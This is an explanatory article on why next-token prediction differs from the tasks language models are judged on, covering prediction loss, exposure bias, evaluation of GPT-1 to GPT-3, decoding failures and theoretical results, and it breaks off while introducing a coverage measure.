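# The gap between next-word prediction and the tasks language models are used for

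## What language models are trained to do and what they are used for

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a passage, it produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Most of the training behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini consists of making these predictions over trillions of words. People mostly use the trained models for other tasks, such as answering questions, translating, summarising and writing code, and judge them by the results. Researchers call these downstream tasks, meaning tasks on which they judge a model although its main training had a different objective.

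Language models have long been used for purposes other than the word prediction they are scored on. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM put them inside speech recognisers. The acoustic part of a recogniser cannot tell "their" from "there", but a language model could rank the two by how well each fitted the neighbouring words. The recogniser was judged by how many words it got wrong, not by its language model's score. Translation systems later used language models in a similar way. According to *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), researchers believed for many years that a good language model was useful only for estimating fluency. Around 2020 language models began to perform whole tasks by themselves, since a model that receives a request as its opening text can often continue with the answer.

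### Tokens and the prediction loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Serrano and colleagues describe the usual way of building a vocabulary of tokens. It starts with single characters, joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Because the pairs are counted in a particular body of text, words from a language that is scarce in that text break into many short tokens, which affects how well the model handles that language.

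Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the prediction loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{-\log p_\theta(x_1)-\log p_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)-\dots-\log p_\theta(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})}{T}.$$

Suppose a text runs "She put the kettle on the" and the next token is "stove". If a model gives "stove" a probability of 0.6, its loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss is 1.20 nats at a probability of 0.3 and 4.61 at 0.01, and it is zero only at a probability of 1. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 nats, whether the token is a comma or the dose of a drug. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^{L}$ and, like loss, is better when lower.

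Training repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. It needs no human labels, because the text supplies both the input and the correct answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that training uses each token twice, first as the target of a prediction and then as context for all later predictions.

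A variant of next-word prediction hides words in the middle of a text. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, learned to fill in blanks such as "She poured the ___ into her cup" using the words on both sides. Its loss was computed only on the hidden tokens. This training suits sorting and labelling text better than writing it. Diffusion language models have since used masked prediction to write text, starting from a fully masked response and filling it in over many steps.

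Predicting text one token at a time does not rule out a good assistant. Multiplying the successive token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that any distribution over texts can take this form, including one made up entirely of excellent answers. Problems with the assistant must therefore come from which texts the model learns, what counts as success, and how training differs from use.

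### Three mismatches

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, write down what a developer would ideally maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{use}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R^*(x,y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from those users actually send, $y$ is the response the model $\pi$ generates, and $R^*$ is the response's true usefulness, which nobody observes directly. They contrast this with fine-tuning on example answers, but it differs even more from pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text.

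The ideal differs from the prediction loss in three ways, one for each symbol. The first is a mismatch of objective, because the ideal measures usefulness while the loss measures the log-probability of an existing text. The second is a mismatch of data, because the ideal draws on users' requests while pretraining draws largely on the web. The third is a mismatch of procedure, because the model generates $y$ itself, whereas in training every prediction follows true text. The three can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

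### Objective: likely text against a good answer

The text after a question on a web page may be an answer, the next question on an exam sheet, a joke, or a popular misconception. A model that has learned to predict web text well gives each of these some probability, which is correct under its training objective.

Even when the good answer is also the likely one, a model's average loss can change very little when it learns to give that answer. If a single token carries the answer in a text of 1,000 tokens, raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss at that position by ln 9, about 2.2 nats. This determines whether the question gets answered, but it lowers the average loss over the text by only about 0.002 nats. A model could get the same improvement by raising every token's probability by a fifth of one percent, for instance from 0.5000 to 0.5011, which no reader would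 notice.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, gave models a long list of labelled lines, each with a number, and asked for the number on one line. Most of the expected reply only repeats the wording of the question, so a model can predict it without looking up the number. In two models, with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the digits of the answer correlated closely with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply showed almost no relation to it. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that models struggle with long texts partly because training gives every token equal weight.

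Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a language model can miscopy strings of zeros and ones even as its average loss on them approaches zero. Their result covers a wide class of transformers, the standard design for language models, when the model always picks its most probable token. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with complete certainty, there must be other strings on which it fails in this way. Roughly, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the model's output, so the model copies the original symbol instead of the new one. That error adds only a bounded amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as the string grows. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the losses on an all-zero string and on the same string ending in a 1 drew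 closer together as the strings grew, although the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop early.

Their other point does not depend on long strings. The loss reflects both accuracy and confidence, so a less accurate model can have a lower loss. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always assigns a probability of 0.99 to its choice would have an average loss of 0.47 nats. A model that answers 85% correctly and always assigns 0.85 would have an average loss of 0.42 nats. The first model's loss is higher because confident errors are penalized heavily.

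The loss is still a reasonable guide in general. Answer-bearing tokens are sparse, but they add up over a whole corpus, and a model that keeps missing them cannot reach the lowest losses. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a sentence that breaks off before the year in which the Declaration of Independence was signed. A model can predict from grammar that a year comes next, but it needs some knowledge of history to predict 1776. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity consistently goes with better task scores on short texts, but that this relation is much weaker on long ones.

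### Data: web text against users' requests

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI stated the problem early and plainly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Contractors also sorted requests that customers sent through the company's programming interface. Of these, 45.6% were for generating text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. Another 12.4% were open-ended questions, 11.2% were brainstorming, 8.4% were chat, 4.2% were summarisation, 3.5% were classification, and 2.6% were questions about a supplied text.

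Those customers were early experimenters, mostly trying models already tuned to follow instructions, and the mix of uses must be different for a present-day assistant that also works as a coding agent. To train the first of the tuned models, the team had to pay people to write instructions, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the untuned GPT-3. Those customers had presumably learned to phrase their requests as the beginnings of documents.

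Serrano and colleagues distinguish between a broad capability that people hope for, a narrower task that researchers can measure, and a product that people use. For example, translating text is a capability, while translating single sentences of newspaper prose between a few languages, scored against reference translations, is a task. A high score on a downstream task closes only part of the gap between pretraining and use, because a model can do well on the task and still translate a handwritten letter in dialect badly.

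### Procedure: true text against the model's own output

During training, a model predicts each token from the true preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. If it gives most of its probability to a wrong word, the loss is high, but the next prediction still starts from the correct word. In use, the model has to continue from whatever it has just written, including any mistakes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake can lead a model into situations it never encountered in training, where it makes further mistakes. This problem is known as exposure bias.

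They tried a remedy on image captions. At each position, they randomly gave the model either the true previous word or one it had generated, using its own words more often as training went on. Scores on a standard measure of overlap with human captions (BLEU-4) rose from 28.8 to 30.6. When the model received only its own words from the start, the score fell to 11.2. So the mismatch had hurt performance, though modestly on this task, and the model still needed the true text during training.

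Bachmann and Nagarajan set out the standard calculation of how errors accumulate. With an error probability of 0.01 at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, about 0.87. The calculation assumes that only one response is right and that any departure from it makes the response wrong. In ordinary writing, however, most sentences have several acceptable continuations. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that these errors are failures of execution. The model may predict well at every step, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could still recover the right answer.

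Yuan and colleagues compared human and generated text by letting a model continue a human passage for 32 tokens and then switching back to the original human continuation. The more strictly the model kept to its most probable choices, the easier its own tokens were to predict, and the harder the first human token after them became. Even random tokens disrupted the prediction of that human token less. People write with some idea of what is coming, but a generated token only has to fit the text before it, and the text after it then adapts to it.

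The gap persists in recent models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examines a four-billion-parameter model trained on text from larger models and finds that it becomes more vulnerable to its own deviations as it writes. The model is small and was not trained on its own output, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a leading assistant. Left-to-right writing is not the cause, because the gap also appears in a diffusion language model. *MemDLM* (2026) compares such a model's loss on true text with some words masked to its loss on text it has partly filled in itself, and finds that the ratio between the two losses rises steeply towards the end of generation.

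### From pretraining to a deployed assistant

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lay out the path from raw text to a product. With post-training (all the later training that adapts a model to its use) split into its usual parts, and with one newer stage added from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it runs as follows:

1. Data collection and curation: developers gather text, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or low-quality material.
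2. Pretraining: weeks or months of next-token prediction on that text produce a base model.
3. Mid-training: the newer stage continues prediction on selected text rich in mathematics, science and code, often with longer passages.
4. Instruction tuning: the model learns by next-token prediction from example requests paired with good responses.
5. Preference training: further training makes the responses people prefer more likely.
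6. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards: the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when a test or an answer key marks them correct.
7. System integration: developers combine the model with a chat interface, filters, web search and other tools.
8. Deployment: the company opens the system to users or to other businesses.
9. Monitoring and updates: developers track how the system performs and revise it.

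Not every model goes through all of these training stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline, which goes straight from instruction tuning to checkable rewards. The team says a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they did not need a second model to imitate human judgement, which would have added its own noise.

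The training stages affect different mismatches. Instruction tuning changes the data but keeps teacher forcing and nearly the same objective as pretraining. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) shows that the two objectives differ only in that instruction tuning sums log-probabilities over the response alone, given the request. Reinforcement learning changes the procedure by training the model on text it has written itself. It also replaces likelihood with a score from a test, an answer key or a model of human preferences, each of which can differ from $R^*$ in its own way.

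## Tests of models trained only to predict text

A base model, which has had no training after pretraining, can only continue a text. Researchers therefore test it on a task by writing the task as an unfinished text whose natural continuation is the answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 this way on several tasks, without changing the model between them, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

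"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 by giving it text to continue. For translation, the prompt was a few pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. The first sentence GPT-2 produced counted as its translation. For summarising, the prompt was a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which internet users write before a short version of a long post. For question answering, the prompt was a passage, the earlier questions and answers about it, the new question, and finally "A:".

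These formats work because ordinary text already contains the tasks. In GPT-2's training data, one page quoted a man who disliked the word "perfume" and thought it sounded better in French as "parfum". Another gave the sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by an English translation in brackets. A model that can use the French can predict the bracketed words much better. Forum posts also contain summaries, and quiz pages print answers under questions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, called these "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

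Radford, Wu and colleagues also gave a more formal reason why a model trained only to predict text could learn other tasks. Suppose a text consists of an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. Ordinary translation training scores a model on only the French tokens, while next-token prediction scores it on every token in the text. A model that predicts the whole text as well as possible therefore also translates as well as possible. This argument applies to a perfect predictor of neatly arranged text. In the team's early experiments, large models did learn tasks from such text, but much more slowly than with direct training.

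### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The first GPT still needed separate training for each task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of one task at a time, with a small new output layer. It beat the earlier best score on Story Cloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, by 86.5% to 77.6%. It also beat the earlier bests on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China, by 59.0% to 53.3%, and on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, by 72.8 to 68.9. Without pretraining, its average score over eight tasks was 14.8 points lower.

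Learning to predict text had clearly helped, but those scores came from the fine-tuned models, so the team also tested the base model by itself. To decide whether a review was favourable, they added "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Results on tests of this kind improved steadily as pretraining went on.

With GPT-2, this side experiment became the main one. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answers. People score about 89. When given an article followed by "TL;DR:", the model wrote summaries that scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without "TL;DR:" the score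 dropped to 15.0, so the cue did make the model summarise.

GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU (also a measure of overlap with a reference) translating French to English, far below the 33.5 of the best system that had learned without translated pairs. The team was surprised that it could translate at all, because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 4.1% correctly. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right.

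The prompts for translation and for Natural Questions contained a few solved examples, so the usual description of these as results without examples is only partly true. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied how GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, performs when given such examples. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts several solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in this study, before the new case, without changing the model's parameters. The table gives some of the scores they reported.

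| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, factual questions (%) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA, questions on a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (%) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
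| RACE, high-school exams (%) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

Examples nearly doubled the translation score but barely changed the school exam scores. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples, no better than chance.

Results on LAMBADA suggest that at least part of the improvement from examples came from information about the format. The test is to predict the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the text shows that the sentence must end there. Most of GPT-2's errors were words that could sensibly have come next in a longer sentence. When Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a series of filled-in blanks, GPT-3 could infer from the examples that the answer was exactly one word. The smallest model in the study got worse by almost 20 points with the same prompts, so a model must also be able to use that information.

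These papers also changed how researchers judged text predictors. The GPT-2 paper still gave the most prominence to language-modelling tests, and GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight. Brown and colleagues left out most of the standard perplexity tests, because their training data contained much of the test text, and tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, nearly all of them tasks. They also looked at tasks because a falling loss might have meant only that larger models were picking up accidental details of the training text. Better scores on many different tasks were evidence against that. Few-shot prompting also made the comparison easier, since researchers could run one model on every test without further training.

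Brown and colleagues nevertheless warned that the pretraining objective might eventually limit what larger text predictors could do, and might already be doing so. One reason was that the loss weights every token equally. They also thought that an assistant might be better understood as acting towards goals than as making predictions. They suggested learning an objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. Developers have since adopted all three, which shows that the additions were useful, but not that prediction had stopped improving.

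### Option scoring and surface form competition

A tester can let a base model write its answer or, on a multiple-choice test, compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options. Free writing is closer to actual use but harder to mark, because a program that looks for an exact match will reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and somebody has to decide where the answer ends. Comparing options avoids both problems. But each probability applies only to the exact wording of the option, so a correct option can get a low probability because the model gives more to other wordings of the same answer.

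*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but a model that interprets the question correctly will put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.40, "a bathtub" 0.25, "whirlpool bath" 0.01 and "puddle" 0.02. The three bath answers total 0.66, so the model would usually produce a good answer if it wrote freely. But the test compares only the right option, "whirlpool bath", with "puddle", and counts "puddle" as the model's choice because its probability is higher.

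Their remedy is to ask how much the question raises the probability of each option. The tester picks the option $y$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})},$$

where $x$ is the full question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". Suppose that after the lead-in alone "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 and "puddle" 0.002. The question has made the bath 100 times more probable and the puddle only 10 times, so the bath wins.

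The choice of rule can matter more than a large difference in model size. These are the scores, in percent, of the same GPT-3 model on the same questions without examples, as Holtzman, West and colleagues measured them:

| Test | Probability of the whole option | Average log-probability per token | Gain over a generic lead-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
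| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag, endings to a passage | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

On OpenBookQA, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 42.8% under the third rule, while a GPT-3 model 65 times its size scored 33.2% under the first. No rule is best on every test. The wrong endings in HellaSwag came from a language model and often sound odd on their own, so it helps to measure how natural each ending is. Many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and dividing an answer's probability by how common the phrase is removes that clue.

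It is less certain how much of this is due to synonyms. To test this, Holtzman, West and colleagues reversed some questions. An original question might be whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model scores the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause, so probability is no longer split between different wordings of an answer. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the correct answer about 50 times less probable in the original but made almost no difference in the reversed version, which is good evidence that the effect exists.

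They also concluded that competition between wordings was the main reason for the low scores under the simpler rules, but their evidence for this is weaker. If this competition was lowering scores under the whole-option rule, those scores should have risen on the reversed questions. They rose for only four of the eight model sizes, and the largest GPT-3's score fell slightly, from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden some of the gain.

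*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which synonyms cannot have changed which option ranks first. If all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, then even adding all of that probability to the second option would not put it first. Options at 0.70 and 0.20 meet this condition, because only 0.10 is left over and the gap is 0.50. In the bath example, at least 0.65 lies outside the list and the gap is 0.01, so synonyms could have changed the result. The paper also reports that prompting a model to put more probability on the listed options does not reliably improve its accuracy.

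### Why the most probable text can be a poor one

When a model writes text, someone must also choose a method for turning its probabilities into words. The most probable text, which is the obvious choice, can be quite unlike the texts the model typically produces when words are drawn at random according to those probabilities. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet nearly every actual run contains dozens of tails, because only one sequence is all heads and an enormous number are typical mixtures. Similarly, a good answer can usually be worded in many acceptable ways, each with a small probability.

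*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports an extreme case in machine translation. Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable complete one. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that was guaranteed to find it. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely drop any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

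In a test of a standard English-to-German system on 2,169 English sentences, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1 BLEU. Ordinary beam search scored 30.3 because it missed the most probable translation for more than half the sentences.

A translation system can rank an empty translation above a correct one, largely because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the system gives each token of a correct 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. An empty translation needs only one token, the marker that ends the text, so it ranks higher if that marker has a probability of 0.001. A system that sampled translations according to their probabilities would return the empty one only about once in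 a thousand times.

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the result as a fault in the model, and they have some evidence of a more general bias towards short output. When they ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. The problem was smaller in a larger and better system, but that system still gave the highest score to the empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. All these systems were trained on translations, so a mismatch between web text and the task cannot be the cause.

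In open-ended writing, searching for probable text tends to produce loops. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, asked GPT-2 to continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts soon kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more, the model stopped immediately, writing nothing, much like the translation systems. The team found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, so a loop strengthens itself. In human writing, by contrast, the model assigned low probabilities to words scattered throughout the text.

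Drawing every token at random according to its probability has the opposite fault. Tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be wrong at a given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. If they total 2% at each step, a text of 200 tokens will contain about four of them, and the model has to continue from each one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 0.9 and the top tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03, it draws from the first three. This produces better text than drawing from all the tokens, even though it discards part of what the model has learned to predict.

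Researchers still debate why loops arise. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models repeat themselves more when their training text contains more repetition. Making a model ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced the looping. *DharmaOCR* (2026) still reports such loops in small models that convert images of pages into text, and concludes that they have no single cause.

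### Base models in 2025 and 2026, and what a score means

Developers who publish base models in 2025 and 2026 still test them largely as Brown and colleagues did, with solved examples in the prompt. Multiple-choice prompts now commonly list all the options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives the letters. Synonyms of the right answer no longer take probability away from it, but the model has to connect each letter with its option, which small models often cannot do. For mathematics and code, the model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Some testers have the model write many solutions to each problem and count the problem as solved if any is right.

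Most of the well-known scores of 2026, especially for long tasks with tools, come from post-trained models. Instruction tuning makes a model respond to a plain request, so these tests no longer need to present the task as an unfinished document. Base-model scores have also become harder to interpret, because many base models have been through mid-training and their abilities no longer show what a model learns from general web text.

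A good score on new questions shows that a model can answer questions of that kind with that prompt and scoring rule. A bad score is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt or scoring rule might raise the score. GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU when translating from French without examples, and 39.2 with a page of examples and the same parameters. The OpenBookQA results show that the choice of scoring rule can also lower a score. A tester needs to try several reasonable ways of eliciting an ability before inferring that a model lacks it.

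A respectable score can show very little ability. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%. The largest GPT-3 scored between 62.5% and 64.0% in tests by Holtzman, West and colleagues, so it had got almost nothing from the passages. A model can also be right for a shallow reason. Radford, Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often answered "who" questions with a name from the passage, which will sometimes be correct.

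It is also unclear how much solved examples teach a model a new task and how much they only help it recognise one from pretraining. Brown and colleagues think both happen, depending on the task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs cannot teach French. But Brown and colleagues also invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 used them correctly in new sentences. Those words cannot have been in its training data, although definitions followed by examples certainly were.

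The test questions themselves may be in the training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them before training GPT-3, but a bug left many in, and a new training run would have cost too much. They instead flagged every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and compared the score on the rest with the full score. They flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the tests, yet most scores hardly changed. In three reading tests, they flagged more than 90% of the questions, but in the cases they inspected, the training data contained only the passages, not the questions and answers. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they found 132 of the 273 questions in the training data, and the score on the unflagged ones was 2.6% lower than the full score. They acknowledge that the unflagged questions might happen to be easier, which would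 hide the benefit of having seen the others.

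## Mathematical results on why prediction helps with other tasks

Test scores show that text predictors can do other tasks, but they don't explain why. The GPT-2 team argued that a model which predicts a whole text as well as possible also translates as well as possible. That argument holds only for a perfect predictor. Every real model falls short of that, and in principle it could make all its mistakes on the tasks people care about. Theorists have since tried to work out how much a small prediction error can worsen performance on another task, and which assumptions they need to prove it.

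### Classification as sentence completion

An early result, in Saunshi, Malladi and Arora's *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), covers only the sorting of text into categories. The paper starts with the example of deciding whether a film review is favourable. One could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" as the next token, but a model will give far more probability to words that start a new sentence, such as "The". Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review helps because it makes words like "good" and "boring" likely. A classifier can multiply the probability of each such word by a weight, positive for praise and negative for complaint, and label the review favourable if the sum is above zero.

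They call a task "natural" if a weighted sum of this kind would classify well using the true next-word probabilities. A task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some set of weights, none larger than $B$ in absolute value, achieves a classification loss of at most $\tau$. The hinge loss, for example, is zero when every total has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. It equals 1 for a useless classifier whose total is always 0. The limit $B$ matters because rare words need large weights. If the words that indicate the class have a combined probability of only 0.1, their weights must be about 10 to bring the total to 1.

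A real model has only estimates of the true probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be its prediction gap, meaning the difference between its loss and the lowest loss possible, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. Let $\gamma$ be, roughly, the share of the training text that resembles the task's text. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, with the best weights, the classification loss using the model's probabilities is at most

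$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, small errors in the word probabilities change the weighted sum only slightly, because no weight exceeds $B$. Second, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the size of those errors when the prediction gap is small, which introduces the square root. Third, dividing by $\gamma$ allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on the task's own texts. If film reviews are a thousandth of the training text, a model with an average gap of $\varepsilon$ could have a gap of $1000\varepsilon$ on reviews and none on anything else.

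A hypothetical example shows how weak the guarantee is. Suppose $B = 10$ and the gap is only 0.0001 nats. If the model had trained only on reviews, prediction errors could add at most 0.14 to the classification loss. If reviews were a thousandth of its training text, the limit would be 4.5, which is useless because a classifier that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. So the theorem gives a reason why better prediction should help, but it can't explain how well actual models do. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be spread more evenly than in this worst case, and they prove a tighter version in which the penalty for a small $\gamma$ nearly disappears if the errors are random and unrelated to the text.

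The paper tested the idea of natural tasks on a small GPT-2. A classifier that saw only the probabilities of about 30 chosen words judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with a suitable prompt added. A classifier that saw 768 random mixtures of all the word probabilities reached 67.5%. When the task was to sort news articles into four subjects, the chosen words gave 83.8% and the random mixtures 58.5%. Both tasks therefore seem to be natural. But a classifier that used the model's internal representation of the text, a list of 768 numbers, did better than either, with 87.5% on the reviews and 90.7% on the news. The theory extends to that representation only under a further assumption, which held only approximately in GPT-2, and the paper does not explain why the representation did better.

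Many tasks are not natural in this sense. For example, whether a review has an even number of words doesn't affect what people write after it, so no choice of completion words would reveal the answer. The theorem is about predicting a single token, so it doesn't cover translations, summaries or proofs, which take many. It also shows only that good weights exist, and finding them still requires labelled examples.

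### Tokens used in similar contexts

In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, Wang (2026) studies what a language model's internal numbers contain. The model stores a list of numbers for each token $v$, called its embedding $E_v$, and computes another list $\Theta$ from the preceding text. The probability of each token is proportional to $\exp(E_v \cdot \Theta)$, so a token is more likely when its embedding has a larger dot product with $\Theta$.

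Training teaches the model how likely each token is to follow a given context. By Bayes' rule, these probabilities also determine which contexts a given token appears in. If two tokens appear in exactly the same contexts and the model predicts perfectly, their embeddings must be identical, provided the model's contexts vary enough to distinguish different embeddings.

Wang's theorem covers imperfect prediction. Let $H$ be the Hellinger distance between the contexts of two tokens, which is 0 if they appear in identical contexts and 1 if they never share one. Let $D$ be the squared distance between their embeddings. Then

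$$\sqrt{1-e^{-cD}}-r\;\le\; H\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-CD}}+r,\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\min\{p(v_1),p(v_2)\}}},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the model, $\varepsilon$ is again the prediction gap and $p(v)$ is how often a token occurs. If $r$ were zero, nearby embeddings would always mean similar contexts, and distant embeddings different ones.

The term $r$ is large for rare tokens. Keeping $r$ below 0.1 requires a prediction gap of less than a hundredth of the rarer token's frequency, which is 0.0001 nats for a token that makes up 1% of all text and 0.0000001 nats for one that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Most words are rare, so the theorem guarantees little about most of the vocabulary. Wang acknowledges that embedding distances may be unreliable for rare tokens.

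Wang also ran a simulation with an artificial language of 48 tokens, divided into 16 groups of three interchangeable tokens. Each token depended on the previous three. A small transformer trained on 500,000 examples with no information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the rank correlation between embedding distance and difference in contexts was 0.79, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The fitted models had prediction gaps of roughly 0.07 to 0.14, and with 48 tokens the average frequency is about 0.02, so $r$ is above 1 for a typical token and the bounds allow any value of $H$. The mechanism evidently works here even though the proof doesn't guarantee it, but a language of 48 tokens is weak evidence about large models.

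This arrangement can make classification easier. In "traveled to Jordan", the words before "Jordan" would suit many other place names. If place names have nearby embeddings, a single weighted sum of the numbers in $\Theta$ can pick up the evidence for all of them, so a classifier needs fewer labelled examples. Wang proves a guarantee of this kind, also assuming that the tokens that fit a context indicate the right label. But words with different meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", can follow many of the same phrases, and a task may depend on telling them apart.

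### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

People now mostly use language models to write responses, not to supply numbers to a classifier, so it matters whether the model gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the best. The method needs a dependable scorer, such as a set of tests for a program. A response with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 18% with 20 samples and 95% with 300.

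Their measure compares the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference distribution of responses $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

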